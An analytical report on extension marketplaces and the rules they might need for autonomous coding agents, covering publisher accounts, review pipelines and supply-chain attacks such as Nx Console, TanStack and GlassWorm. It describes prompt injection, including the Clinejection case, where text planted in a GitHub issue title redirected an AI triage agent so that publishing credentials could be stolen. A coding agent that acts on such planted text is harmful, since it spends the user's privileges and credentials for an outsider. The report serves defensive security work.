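# Marketplace rules for extensions that run autonomous coding agents

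## How an extension reaches a developer's machine, and what a coding agent adds

An extension is an add-on that a user installs into a code editor or a web browser. It might add support for a programming language, block advertisements or change the colour scheme. Most users find extensions through a marketplace, a service that lists, hosts and delivers them. The marketplace's operator sets the rules for who may publish, what checks an extension must pass before it is listed, how updates are delivered, and when an extension must be removed. Marketplaces now also distribute coding agents, AI programs that carry out software tasks by reading files, editing code and running commands in a loop. A developer may leave an agent running unwatched for long stretches.

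Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, is a good example of how extensions reach developers. *My productivity is boosted, but* (Lyu, Yang et al., 2025) cites a 2024 Stack Overflow survey in which 74% of developers used VS Code. Several newer editors build on its code and run the same extensions.

### From the author's computer to the editor

Microsoft's instructions for extension authors include a small sample, Word Count, that reports the number of words in a Markdown document. A real extension like it would reach a developer's machine as follows.

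The author begins with a folder of code and a manifest, the file that holds the extension's basic facts. Microsoft's *Extension Manifest* lists four required fields: the extension's name, its version number, its publisher, and the editor versions it supports. Optional fields give the file where the code starts, the outside software libraries it needs, and any other extensions to install with it. Browser extensions must declare the permissions they want, but this manifest has no field for permissions, so Word Count's author has nowhere to state that the extension only needs to read Markdown files.

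A command-line tool called vsce then packs the folder into a single file, here wordcount-0.1.0.vsix. Before packing, it runs any build step in the manifest. Word Count's build step translates the source code into the JavaScript that the editor runs. Users therefore receive code built on somebody's computer, and that code may not match the source code the author shows on GitHub. Microsoft's *Publishing Extensions* explains that an author can also attach separate packages for ten platforms to one version number, so Windows and Mac users of the same version may be running different files.

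To upload the package, the author needs a publisher account, which has a permanent identifier. Authors have usually proved their identity with a personal access token, a stored secret that lets a program act for the account. Microsoft plans to retire these tokens in December 2026, according to a guide by the Japanese IT company Classmethod.

The marketplace then scans the package with several antivirus engines and withholds it from the public until the scan is clear, according to Microsoft's *Extension runtime security*. It also runs the extension in an isolated virtual machine to see what it does, searches the files for leaked passwords and keys, and refuses names that belong to official publishers or popular extensions. Because antivirus databases can lag behind new malware, the marketplace scans each package again shortly after publication and rescans the whole catalogue periodically,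 according to Microsoft's *Security and Trust in Visual Studio Marketplace* (2025). Security engineers examine packages that these later checks flag or that users report, so most extensions reach the public without anyone at Microsoft having read them. The marketplace signs each package it accepts, and VS Code checks that signature at installation.

The extension now has a public page with its description, install count, ratings and publisher. A blue tick beside the publisher's name means the publisher has proved control of a web domain and has stayed in good standing for at least six months. The tick gives users some information about the publisher's identity but very little about the code.

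When a user clicks Install, the editor downloads the package and unpacks it into a folder in the user's home directory. Since version 1.97, VS Code has also asked the user to confirm trust in a publisher the first time they install one of its extensions. Users may not expect this trust to extend to the publishers of any other extensions installed with it, either because the extension depends on them or because it is a "pack" that installs a whole set. Users can also install a .vsix file directly, perhaps from a project's GitHub page, which bypasses the marketplace's checks.

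Installing an extension does not start its main code. The manifest lists activation events, which cause the editor to load that code. Word Count loads when the user opens a Markdown file. Other extensions load when a folder contains a particular file, when a chat assistant calls one of their tools, or whenever the editor starts. Microsoft's *Activation Events* recommends using the start-up event only if nothing else will do, but this is advice about courtesy and speed, and an author who wants code to run each time the editor starts can still choose it.

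Finally, if the author publishes version 0.1.1, the editor installs it, by default without asking. Starting with version 1.123, released on June 3, 2026, VS Code waits two hours before doing so, although InfoQ (2026) reports an exemption for "trusted publishers" such as Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI. Some new code arrives outside this channel. ReSharper, a code-analysis extension from the Czech software company JetBrains, relies on a separate backend program. When a new version of the extension needs a new backend, the extension downloads it the next time the user opens a project, as JetBrains' *Update, disable, and uninstall* describes. This is an ordinary engineering choice, but it means that a scan of the .vsix file does not always cover everything that will run.

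### Who runs the marketplaces

Microsoft runs the Visual Studio Marketplace, which offers extensions for VS Code. Lyu and colleagues found 66,053 VS Code extensions there on November 28, 2024. That count is two years old, and the catalogue has surely grown.

Open VSX is the main alternative to Microsoft's marketplace. The Eclipse Foundation, a non-profit based in Brussels, runs it on open-source software. It supplies extensions to editors derived from VS Code, which Microsoft's terms bar from its own marketplace. *Open VSX Registry surpasses 300 million monthly downloads* (Loungou, 2026) lists Cursor, Windsurf, Google's Antigravity and Amazon's Kiro among its users. In March 2026 it held more than 10,000 extensions from over 6,500 publishers, and by April the Eclipse Foundation was reporting over 12,000 extensions from more than 8,000 publishers. A later Eclipse Foundation announcement, *Open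 VSX 1.0.0*, put downloads at more than 600 million a month. Downloads don't reliably show how many people use it, because automated traffic is heavy enough that the foundation has begun to limit it. Open VSX has fewer than a fifth as many extensions as Microsoft had in 2024, so many familiar extensions are missing.

Publishing on Open VSX requires a signed agreement and a licence for the extension. Since early 2026 the registry has also checked packages for impersonation, exposed credentials and known malicious patterns before publication. The Eclipse Foundation says the registry has no update mechanism and that each editor decides when to fetch a new version, so any rule about update timing would have to apply to the editors.

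Cursor, an AI-centred editor from the company Anysphere, routes extension downloads from Open VSX through its own proxy, which runs commercial malware analysis before offering an extension. Anysphere also publishes its own replacements for some popular extensions that Open VSX lacks. The proxy works as a mirror, a service that holds copies of extensions from elsewhere, and it synchronises only periodically. In one forum thread, *Extension not searchable / stuck on old version in Cursor Marketplace*, an extension author found that a new release had not yet come through. This lag can delay security fixes as well as malware.

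Cursor's *Extensions* warns that the same identifier can point to different publishers, or to different code, on Open VSX and on Microsoft's marketplace. A developer who switches editors and reinstalls from the same list of identifiers may not get the extensions they had before.

Cursor also lists plugins, a different kind of package. A plugin can bundle skills (instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular task) with MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol standard. An unofficial tracker, ai-tools-radar's *Marketplace Plugins*, counted 106 plugins on April 21, 2026, including 99 from outside companies and developers.

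JetBrains runs JetBrains Marketplace for its own editors, including IntelliJ IDEA and PyCharm. Google's Chrome Web Store and Mozilla's Firefox Add-ons are the two main marketplaces for browser extensions. These systems do not share packages with VS Code, though publishers often work across several of them. ReSharper updates from Microsoft's marketplace in VS Code and from Open VSX in Cursor and Antigravity, so it is subject to both marketplaces' rules.

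### What an ordinary extension can already do

VS Code runs extensions in a process called the extension host, which has the same permissions as the editor, and the editor runs under the user's account. According to Microsoft's security documentation, an extension can read and write files on the machine, make network requests, start other programs and change workspace settings. A dishonest author could therefore make Word Count read the private keys that the developer uses to log in to servers and send them to a stranger, while the extension still counted words correctly.

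VS Code has a safety mode for unfamiliar projects, Workspace Trust, which disables or limits features such as the terminal, debugging and AI agents until the user marks the folder as trusted. It protects against dangerous projects, but *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (Brandes, 2026) notes, citing Microsoft's documentation, that it cannot stop a malicious extension from running code and ignoring the restrictions.

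### What a coding agent adds

Even a word counter has all these powers, so a criminal gains no extra access to the machine by putting a language model inside a malicious extension. The case for special rules therefore has to rest on what legitimate agents do, and on how hard it becomes to tell them from malicious ones.

Coding agents run commands as part of their normal work. Cline, an agent that comes as a VS Code extension, runs its commands in the editor's terminal panels, where the user can watch them in real time, according to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of the source code of coding agents. A colour theme that opens a terminal and contacts an unknown server looks suspicious to a scanner or a person, but an agent routinely does similar things when it installs libraries, runs tests and fetches web pages. A marketplace that watches extensions in a sandbox therefore loses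 one of its better clues for telling malicious agents from safe ones.

An agent also uses the credentials on a developer's machine. Brandes describes the editor as the meeting point of source code, terminals, local credentials, cloud command-line tools and internal repositories. Any extension installed there is close to sensitive material, but an agent also pushes code under the developer's name and runs cloud commands under the developer's login. Brandes proposes a scale of execution authority from 0 to 3 and puts extensions with terminal access or agent behaviour at about 2, the level for software that handles source code and limited secrets. That seems low for some setups. Level 3 covers anything that can affect production systems or cloud resources, which includes an agent whose terminal is logged in to a company's live cloud account. Brandes scores an artifact in its context of use,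 so the same agent could be a 2 on one laptop and a 3 on another.

The largest change is that an agent's behaviour depends on text it reads at run time. A reviewer could in principle learn what Word Count does by reading its code, but an agent's code mostly passes text to a language model and carries out the actions that the model returns. The text includes the user's request, project files, web pages and the output of earlier commands. Cline can also read the editor's list of errors and warnings and the contents of the terminal. Outsiders write much of this text, and if they put instructions in it, the agent may follow them. This is called prompt injection, and it can change what the agent does without any change to the package on the marketplace.

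The contents of agent add-ons pose the same problem. *On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins* (2026) counted 39,287 skills and 20,280 components of all other types in the plugin marketplaces for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in March 2026. Skills consist mainly of plain-language instructions. An antivirus engine looks for malicious code, and a paragraph of English that tells an agent to copy a file somewhere is not obviously code.

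Lyu and colleagues identified 1,085 AI extensions among the 66,053 on Visual Studio Marketplace in November 2024, or 1.64% of the total. They gathered 1,962 candidates by search, category, tag and description, then had a language model classify them. The model had reached about 96% precision and 97% recall on 322 candidates that two of the researchers had labelled by hand. The 1,085 include any extension with an AI component that assists its work, even simple code completion, so this is not a count of agents. The researchers still described agent mode as emerging. The count is also old for this field, because 90% of the extensions in it had appeared in 2023 and 2024.

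Their finding that the ten most popular AI extensions accounted for 86% of all AI extension installs may matter more for rule-making. If that still holds, a marketplace could closely examine the agents that most people use without hiring many reviewers. Reviewing the remaining thousand or so would be harder.

Marketplace rules also apply to only some agents. Cline was the only agent in the *Inside the Scaffold* comparison that ran as an editor extension; the others were command-line programs or servers, which developers can install without using an extension marketplace. Rules that made extensions very burdensome to publish would give authors a reason to leave the marketplaces, and their users would follow.

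### Five routes of attack

An attacker can turn this delivery chain against developers in five ways.

- Malicious from the start: an author publishes an extension that was always meant to do harm, usually behind a feature that works.
- Impersonation of a known extension: an attacker copies the name, icon or description of a trusted extension and waits for people to install the wrong one.
- Takeover of a publisher: an attacker gains control of an honest publisher's account, token or build system and sends a harmful update to the existing users.
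- Tampering inside the marketplace: an attacker changes or replaces a package after the publisher has uploaded it, either in the marketplace itself or in a mirror.
- Redirection of an honest agent after installation: an outsider plants text that the agent will read, and the agent acts on it with the user's privileges.

These routes enter the chain at different points, so they need different rules. Checks on new publishers and new packages can catch malicious newcomers and impostors. They are much weaker against a takeover, because the harmful version is published under an established name with a good record, and automatic updates deliver it to people who installed the extension months earlier. Tampering happens after the author has finished the extension, so only a check on the finished package can expose it. Redirection passes all of these checks, since the author is honest, the scan is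 clean and the signature is valid. Redirection can also lead to a takeover, because extension authors use coding agents too, and an agent that follows planted text on an author's computer could hand over the credentials for publishing the next update.

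## Publisher accounts and release pipelines

A marketplace cannot directly verify who uploaded a package. It checks a credential and, if the credential is valid, accepts the package as the publisher's own work. Publishing rules therefore have to specify who can get a credential, how long it remains valid, and whether one credential should be enough to release new code to all of the extension's users.

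### How a marketplace decides who may publish

Anyone with a Microsoft account can become a publisher on the Visual Studio Marketplace. Microsoft's publishing guide tells publishers to create an access token that is valid for every organisation they belong to in Azure DevOps, the service that handles the marketplace's accounts. Uploads fail if the token covers only one organisation. Microsoft's *Retirement of Global Personal Access Tokens in Azure DevOps* (2025) describes these tokens as a concentrated security risk. Microsoft originally planned to disable them on December 1, 2026, the deadline Classmethod's guide is based on. In October it moved the date to January 27, 2027, so the tokens still work.

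The blue verified badge has stricter requirements. The publisher must prove control of a web domain by adding a code to its DNS settings, the public records that direct its traffic. Free subdomains, such as those from GitHub, do not qualify, and Microsoft's staff review each request. In 2025 Microsoft added the six-month rule, which stops criminals from getting the badge with a domain they registered days earlier.

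According to its publishing guide, Open VSX lets a user create a namespace, the prefix that identifies a publisher's extensions, without becoming its verified owner. The user has to claim ownership separately. Burtson Labs' *Extension Verification* shows that Cursor's request form asks for a verified Open VSX namespace and a page on the publisher's website that links back to the Open VSX listing.

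All of these checks connect an account to a domain or website. They give users good reason to believe that an extension with Docker's name and badge comes from Docker's account. They cannot establish who wrote the latest version, or whether the person now using the account is the one who passed the check. The six-month rule also makes an account with a long clean record more useful to a thief than a new one.

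Trusted publishing removes the need for a long-lived token, which a developer could paste into a file by mistake. The publisher tells the registry once which code repository and automated workflow may release the package. When that workflow runs, the build service issues a signed statement of the workflow's identity using the OpenID Connect (OIDC) standard. The registry compares the statement with what the publisher registered and, if they match, returns a temporary credential. On NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET platform, that credential works once and expires after about an hour, according to Microsoft.

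Authors can get much the same result on the Visual Studio Marketplace through Entra, Microsoft's identity service. In Open VSX's guide, authors pass an access token to a command-line tool.

### The Nx Console attack

Nx Console is an editor extension for Nx, a build tool for large software projects. On May 18, 2026, an attacker published a malicious version, 18.95.0, to the Visual Studio Marketplace and Open VSX. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) reports that the extension had roughly 2.2 million installs and a verified badge. Nx's account, Hsu's *Postmortem*, traces the release to one contributor's computer a week earlier.

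On the evening of May 11 (UTC), the contributor installed the software libraries for a project outside Nx. One was a malicious version of a package from TanStack, a family of open-source libraries for web developers. It fetched a program that searched the computer for credentials and took the token that GitHub's command-line tool uses to act for a logged-in developer. The malware was using the token within 74 seconds. The attacker then added a workflow designed to extract the organisation's secrets, disguised the change as the work of a trusted bot, and deleted records of workflow runs in several repositories.

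TanStack's compromise became public a few hours later. Nx's internal repositories were clean, so the company did not realise it was affected. The attacker came back on the night of May 15 with different tools, which Hsu thinks could mean somebody had resold the token. The evidence was in Nx's audit log throughout, but nobody was monitoring the log.

At 12:30 on May 18 the attacker uploaded version 18.95.0 as the contributor. It passed Microsoft's automated checks, and Open VSX made it public three minutes later. A maintainer who was not expecting a release withdrew it from Microsoft's marketplace after about 17 minutes, and from Open VSX at 13:09. Once the editor loaded the extension, it collected cloud credentials, private login keys, GitHub and npm tokens and the contents of open password-manager sessions. It also installed a backdoor that would survive a restart.

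The update reached GitHub, which Microsoft owns, in those seventeen minutes. An employee's editor installed it automatically, according to Hartman. *Investigating unauthorized access to GitHub-owned repositories* (Wales, 2026), by GitHub's security chief, reports that the company detected and contained the compromise of the employee's device the same day. It calls the attacker's claim of about 3,800 stolen repositories "directionally consistent" with the investigation. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Security incident impacting GitHub internal repositories* (2026) repeats the figure and adds that the repositories held proprietary source code and internal configuration data. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *GitHub Breach Traced to Malicious 'Nx Console' VS Code Extension*, GitHub replaced its most important secrets while a group called TeamPCP was allegedly offering the data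 for $95,000.

### Four causes and one new rule

Hsu identifies four causes and argues that removing any one of them would have broken the chain.

1. Attackers had compromised TanStack's release process, so the malicious packages looked like genuine releases to anyone who installed them. Waiting before installing a new version was the only defence left to users.
2. The outside project had that defence. Its settings told the package installer, pnpm, to refuse anything less than seven days old, and the malicious package was 77 minutes old. But the project also pinned an older version of pnpm that did not support the setting and ignored it without a warning.
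3. Any program running under the contributor's account could get hold of the GitHub token. Nx had a practice of keeping it in a password manager that supplied it only when needed, but did not check whether contributors followed it.
4. Any core contributor could release Nx Console alone.

Only the fourth would be easy to address with a marketplace rule. Nx now requires every release of the extension to be approved by someone other than the person who started it, and enforces this through GitHub. It also monitors its audit log for suspicious events and has banned direct use of GitHub's command-line tool on developers' machines.

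Nx already required approval for its main products before the attack but had overlooked Nx Console. The ignored pnpm setting and the unchecked password-manager practice were similar failures. In each case, somebody had chosen the right protection, but it was not working on the machine or project that needed it. This is a good reason for marketplaces to enforce approval themselves rather than just recommend it.

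Hsu's timeline has a gap between the last recorded use of the stolen token, early on May 16, and the release two days later. The postmortem does not explain exactly how the attacker went from using that token to publishing on the marketplaces. The gap matters for the remedy because an approval step in GitHub controls only releases that go through GitHub, and an attacker who has copied a marketplace token can upload a package directly.

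### Why trusted publishing failed at TanStack

TanStack had adopted trusted publishing to get rid of stored tokens, and every maintainer used two-factor login, according to CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*. On May 11 attackers still published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, without stealing any maintainer's account.

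GitHub can run a project's workflows automatically when outsiders propose changes. At TanStack, this let the attackers run code in one workflow and plant altered files in a cache, a store of files that workflows reuse to save time. InfoQ reports that many organisations do not realise that separate workflows share this cache. The release workflow, the only one npm trusted, loaded the planted files and ran the attackers' code, which could then obtain the temporary credential. The request passed npm's check because it came from TanStack's approved workflow.

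The malicious packages carried valid provenance, a signed record of where and how a package was built. According to devtake's summary of TanStack's postmortem, the malware broke the project's tests, so the workflow skipped its normal publishing step. The packages were still published because code inside the workflow could request publishing rights without waiting for that step.

Trusted publishing thus requires a publisher to protect all the code that its release workflow runs, instead of a stored token. This is usually an improvement, since a token can leak from many places and remain useful for months, while an attacker has to be inside the workflow when it runs. But trusted publishing protects a publisher less than the name suggests if outsiders can influence the workflow. TanStack has since emptied its caches, removed the unsafe workflow patterns and tightened its publishing controls.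 Limiting publishing rights to a small final job that starts only after the tests have passed and a person has approved the release would also help.

### Three earlier takeovers

The December 2024 attack on Cyberhaven, a data security company that published a Chrome extension, is a useful warning about login rules. On December 24, an employee received a fake email that led to a genuine Google page asking permission for an outside application called "Privacy Policy Extension". He agreed, and the attackers used that permission to upload a malicious update. According to the company's technical account, Cyberhaven (2024), his Google password was never compromised, although the chief executive had first described the attack as a compromise of the employee's credentials. The employee had multi-factor login and Google's Advanced Protection, but Google did not prompt him for a second factor.

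The malicious version passed the store's review and then sought access to Facebook advertising accounts. Cyberhaven removed it within an hour of noticing, but browsers had been exposed for more than 30 hours, according to The Record's *Cyber startup employee hacked to distribute malicious Chrome extension*. Cyberhaven's *Final analysis* (2025) cites an outside investigation that found over 30 other potentially compromised extensions, with more than 2.6 million users in total. The company ended its developers' permanent access to the store and now requires its security team to approve any application that asks for permissions.

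In 2025, the security company Wiz found Open VSX publishing tokens that developers had accidentally left in public code. The Eclipse Foundation confirms in *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) that attackers used some of the tokens to publish malicious extensions. Koi Security, which named the campaign GlassWorm, called it a self-propagating worm. The foundation disputes this, because the malware stole credentials that could extend the attack but did not spread by itself. It also believes that the reported 35,800 downloads overstate the number of victims, since bots and the attackers inflated the count. The foundation has an interest in a smaller number, but the registry's download counts are unreliable.

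The foundation revoked the tokens, shortened the default life of new ones and gave them a recognisable prefix so that scanners could find leaks. *Eclipse Open VSX Registry Security Advisory* (Loungou, 2025) describes a flaw in the registry's automated publishing system, repaired earlier that year, that could have allowed unauthorised uploads. The foundation found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw, but deactivated 81 extensions as a precaution.

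The third case involves Cline, the coding agent described earlier. In December 2025 its maintainers set up an AI agent to sort the problem reports that users file on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent had permission to run commands. The security researcher adnanthekhan showed in *Clinejection* that text planted in a report's title could redirect the agent, and that an attacker could then steal the credentials for publishing Cline. He reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, and tried several more times to reach the company. Cline fixed it on February 9, after he had published his findings.

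Cline then told him that it had replaced every publishing credential, but it had deleted the wrong npm token. On February 17, somebody used the token that was still active to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. Cline's advisory in the vulnerability database OSV describes the only change as an added instruction that installed OpenClaw, an unrelated and harmless open-source package. The version remained available for about eight hours. The Hacker News (2026) confirms that the VS Code extension and the JetBrains plugin were not affected, but by adnanthekhan's account, the same flaw exposed the tokens for both extension marketplaces.

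Cline's mistake is common. In June 2026 Microsoft disabled more than 70 GitHub repositories that hackers had compromised. Someone had forgotten to change compromised credentials, according to Fadilpašić's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* (2026). A marketplace could help prevent this mistake by giving publishers a single control that cancels every credential on the account.

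### Which rules would have helped

The table gives a judgement on whether each of three rules would have stopped each attack.

| Attack | What the attacker used | Short-lived credentials | Phishing-resistant login | Second person's approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberhaven, December 2024 | Permission granted to a malicious application | No | No | Yes, if the store enforced it |
| GlassWorm, October 2025 | Tokens left in public code | Mostly | No | Yes, if Open VSX enforced it |
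| Cline, February 2026 | A token that Cline had failed to revoke | Yes | No | Yes, if npm enforced it |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Code running inside the release workflow | No | No | Probably |
| Nx Console, May 2026 | A contributor's GitHub token | Probably not | No | Yes |

Short-lived credentials limit the damage from leaks. A token that expired within an hour would have been useless to most of the people who found one in public code, and at Cline it would have expired long before February 17. Short-lived credentials would not have fixed Cline's original vulnerability, because the attacker could run code inside a publishing workflow, much as at TanStack. *Eliminating long-lived credentials with trusted publishing*, a summary of a 2026 talk by Mike Fiedler, reasonably describes the method as protection against theft of long-lived credentials but not a complete solution. All marketplaces should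 offer trusted publishing and then stop accepting permanent tokens. Tokens should also cover a single extension. Both the Visual Studio Marketplace and Open VSX tie them to the publisher, adnanthekhan notes, so the token for Cline's experimental nightly builds could also have published the main product.

Phishing-resistant login, meaning a passkey or hardware key that responds only to the genuine website, would not have stopped any of the five attacks. It is still useful, but a list of successful takeovers will always make it look weak because the attacks it defeats don't produce postmortems. Stolen accounts are also plentiful. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reports that attackers used 4,837 compromised GitHub accounts to propose changes to 61,764 repositories. Strong login costs little and should be a minimum for every publisher. The Cyberhaven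 case also suggests that no outside application should gain the right to publish through a single click on a permission page.

Approval by a second person has the best record in the table, but whether it works depends on where the check happens. Cline already required a maintainer's approval for its production releases, but on February 17 the attacker bypassed it by using the stolen token to publish directly to npm. The marketplace itself therefore has to hold each new version until a second member of the publisher's team, signed in separately, releases it. GitHub, which runs npm, has outlined a similar idea called staged publishing, according to devtake.

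GitHub holds malicious workflows for approval, but Zorz (2026), in *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign*, found that the hold did not apply to private repositories, and attackers were taking secrets from those in October. Approvers can also miss malicious changes. At TanStack, an attacker could have left the altered files in place until the maintainers approved a real release. Requiring approval would still have stopped the actual attack, provided that the workflow could not start without it, because nobody had decided to release anything that evening.

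The case for fresh checks when an extension changes owners rests more on reasoning than on evidence, since none of these five attacks involved a sale or a quiet handover. The reasoning is still sound, because users trusted the old owner and automatic updates would give the new one access to their machines. Microsoft withdraws the verified badge if a publisher changes its display name, but this misses a buyer who keeps the name, as a dishonest one has good reason to do. Better triggers would be a new administrator, a new recovery address or a transfer of the verified domain. The marketplace could then suspend the badge, tell users, and hold updates until the new owner passes the original checks.

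### The burden on lone maintainers

Many extensions have a single unpaid author, who could find these rules a nuisance and has no second person to ask for approval. According to the Eclipse Foundation's April 2026 figures, Open VSX had about three extensions for every two publishers, so small publishers must be very common there. If the rules become too tiresome, some authors will stop releasing security fixes or leave the marketplace.

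Trusted publishing is harder than it should be for these authors. Classmethod describes the Entra route as realistically difficult for someone using GitHub's build service with a personal account. The release guide for probe-rs, a small open-source project, shows why. The project needed its own Entra organisation, a registered application, a rule linking that application to one GitHub workflow, and membership of the marketplace publisher for the application's identity. That is a lot of administration for a small extension, but the fault is in Microsoft's design, not in short-lived credentials. npm and NuGet let authors set up trusted publishing directly with the registry, and the extension marketplaces could do the same.

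Approval by a second person needs a different solution, because a lone author has no colleague to ask. It is fairest to require it only for extensions above some number of installs and for coding agents that run commands, where a bad release would do the most damage. This need not affect many publishers, because a handful of AI extensions account for most installs, and most products of that size have a team behind them. A developer who publishes a popular agent alone could instead confirm each release from a second device and wait a day before it goes out. That is weaker than approval by another person, and nobody has tested it at scale.

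Lone authors have one advantage over teams because attackers have fewer people to target. TanStack had seven maintainers with publishing rights, and according to devtake, any one of their credentials would have been enough to release a package. Adding maintainers makes a project safer only if a release needs two of them. If each can publish alone, every new maintainer adds another computer that an attacker could break into.

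## Review by extension marketplaces

A valid credential shows which account a package came from, and review lets the marketplace check what is inside it. Reviewers have little time because authors expect a new version to go live within minutes. They also have to review every release, because an extension that was harmless in one version can steal passwords in the next.

### How a package moves through review

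Review usually starts with the name. The marketplace compares new names with those of well-known publishers and extensions to catch impostors that users might mistake for them. In June 2025 Microsoft was extending this comparison to catch extensions that copied another extension's logo or code repository link. The comparison takes few resources, but it works only if the marketplace knows the genuine name.

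The secret scan looks for passwords, keys and tokens that the author packed by accident. An extension package is a compressed folder that anyone can unzip, so any secret inside it is public. Researchers at Wiz found more than 550 working secrets in over 500 extensions, according to The Hacker News' *Visual Studio Code* archive. Some were publishing tokens that would have let a stranger send an update to about 150,000 installations.

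The malware scan compares the files with patterns from known malware. Open VSX also planned to look for unexpected binaries, compiled programs that a reviewer cannot easily read. These scans detect reused malicious code, but they can miss an extension that contains no malware when submitted and downloads it later.

A test run can catch that kind of extension by recording which files it opens, which programs it starts and which servers it contacts, but only if the extension misbehaves during the test. Cohen (2025) points out in *JavaSith* that a test can miss code that runs only under certain conditions, such as after a user action. Cohen's tool runs an extension in a simulated editor or browser, moves the clock forward and imitates visits to sensitive pages, such as a Microsoft login page, to see whether any hidden code starts.

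Human reviewers read very few packages. Open VSX's administrators examine those that automated checks have quarantined, and Microsoft's engineers examine flagged ones. Even a careful reviewer can miss malicious code. The criminals behind GlassWorm wrote theirs in invisible characters, which would have looked like blank space in an ordinary editor.

According to Koi, Open VSX stores each upload but blocks downloads until the package passes its checks. Quick checks run first, and the registry immediately rejects a package that fails one. Slower scanners then run in parallel, and the registry publishes the package once it has passed all of them. In February 2026 Koi found that if the scanners failed to start, the registry acted as if there were nothing to scan and marked the package as passed. The Open VSX team fixed the bug three days after Koi reported it. The foundation had planned to monitor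 uploads that month without blocking any, so the bug may have done little harm. A marketplace should still hold any package that its scanners have failed to check.

The table compares the two main marketplaces for VS Code extensions. It draws on Microsoft's account from June 2025 and two Eclipse Foundation announcements, *Short-Term Security Improvements for Open VSX* and *Strengthening supply-chain security in Open VSX*.

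| Check | Visual Studio Marketplace | Open VSX |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Refuses names that users could easily confuse with a popular publisher's | Looks for clear impersonation of an extension or namespace |
| Secrets | Searches the package for passwords and keys | Searches the package for passwords and keys |
| Malware | Several antivirus engines | Known malicious patterns and unexpected binaries |
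| Test run | Every VS Code package | Not among the announced checks |
| Human reading | Packages that later checks flag or users report | Quarantined packages and borderline cases |
| Rescan | Shortly after publication, then periodic scans of the whole catalogue | Left for a later phase |

Updates go through the same process as first versions. Hsu's timeline of the Nx Console attack shows that both marketplaces scanned a new version of an established extension. Neither marketplace lists extra checks for updates that add a new ability, such as running commands, although extra checks would be most useful then.

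Google's Chrome Web Store combines automated scanning with manual review, as Cohen describes. That combination still passed the malicious Cyberhaven update in December 2024.

### What review catches

Microsoft reports that between January 1 and June 11, 2025, it reviewed 136 extensions for malicious code and removed 110 of them, or 81%. Its engineers' close reviews therefore usually confirmed the suspicion, but the figures don't show how many malicious extensions nobody suspected. Users also reported more than 100 extensions in the same period, so many of the removals may have come from user reports rather than Microsoft's scanners.

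An older count by a group of Israeli researchers is much larger. According to Tech Newsday's *Malicious code in millions of installs traced to Microsoft Visual Studio*, their scanning tool, ExtensionTotal, found 1,283 extensions with known malicious code, 1,452 that ran unknown programs and 8,161 that contacted fixed internet addresses. The researchers also published a copy of the popular Dracula Official theme under the name "Darcula", with code that collected information about the user's computer, and people at a listed company and at major security firms installed it.

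The 1,283 flagged extensions are more than ten times Microsoft's 110 removals, but the two numbers measure different things. A pattern-matching tool can also flag a legitimate extension for including a suspicious library, so without an error rate, nobody can tell how many of the 1,283 were dangerous. Contact with a fixed address is even weaker evidence, because a legitimate extension may use one to reach its own company's server.

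*Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) combined several weak clues to narrow 5,551 browser extensions to a set of candidates for people to check by hand. The clues included a publisher with a poor or very short record, few installs or a sudden jump in them, signs of fake reviews, a recent release, and code deliberately made hard to read. The researchers designed the filter to catch every extension they already knew to be malicious. That is sensible for a research project, but a marketplace using the same filter would also flag many honest newcomers, who also have few installs and no record.

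The same clues would have worked unevenly on attacks against code editors. They would have worked very well on a counterfeit from a new account, but poorly on Nx Console, because it was a popular extension from a verified publisher. Its malicious version was a recent release, but a recent release date doesn't distinguish a malicious update from a legitimate one.

Cohen reports that JavaSith would have flagged the code in the Cyberhaven update. It also caught VS Code extensions that, in April 2025, posed as tools such as the code formatter Prettier and secretly installed cryptocurrency miners. Some of those extensions then installed the genuine tool, so users got what they expected. These results show that better test runs could expose hidden behaviour, but finding an attack that researchers already understand is easier than picking one out of thousands of unfamiliar uploads.

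### What gets through

The malicious version of Nx Console passed Microsoft's signing checks, manifest validation and basic malware scan, as well as the scan at Open VSX. A routine email from Microsoft's marketplace about the new release alerted the maintainer who withdrew it. Scanners could not detect that the release was unplanned, because only the publisher's team knew this.

Some attackers add malicious code only after an extension's first review. On October 31, 2025, a publisher put a harmless extension for the programming language Solidity on Open VSX. The next day, after it had reached 14,000 downloads, an update added software that gave the attacker remote control of users' computers. The update also included techniques to avoid detection in a test run. A marketplace that reviewed first versions most closely would have examined the harmless version more carefully than the malicious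 one.

#### The fake Moltbot assistant

On January 27, 2026, a user called "clawdbot" published a fake extension, ClawdBot Agent, on the Visual Studio Marketplace, according to The Hacker News (2026). It imitated Moltbot, formerly Clawdbot, an open-source assistant that had suddenly become popular. Moltbot's team had never made a VS Code extension, so the marketplace had no genuine listing to compare with the fake.

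*Fake Clawdbot VS Code Extension Installs ScreenConnect RAT* (Eriksen, 2026) describes an extension that worked as advertised and offered a choice of seven AI providers. But each time the editor started, the extension also fetched a list of files from the attackers' server, downloaded them and ran them on Windows machines. The files installed ScreenConnect, a legitimate program that IT departments use for remote support, with settings that connected it to the attackers.

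This design weakened several checks. The package contained a downloader instead of the remote-access program, so a scan of the package had less to find. That program, ScreenConnect, is legitimate software, and Kaspersky's antivirus engine labelled it "not a virus". The attackers' server also controlled whether the extension downloaded anything, so they could have turned downloads off during Microsoft's test run, though there is no evidence that they did.

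Eriksen wrote the analysis for the security company Aikido, which detected the extension automatically on the day it appeared. Microsoft removed the extension soon after Aikido reported it. So an automated scanner could have caught it before any developer installed it.

#### Counterfeits on Open VSX

The Eclipse Foundation planned to start blocking suspicious uploads in March 2026. Copycats kept getting in.

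In April, The Hacker News reported that researchers had found 73 clones of real extensions on Open VSX and confirmed that six were malicious. The others appeared to be harmless placeholders that would turn malicious in a later update.

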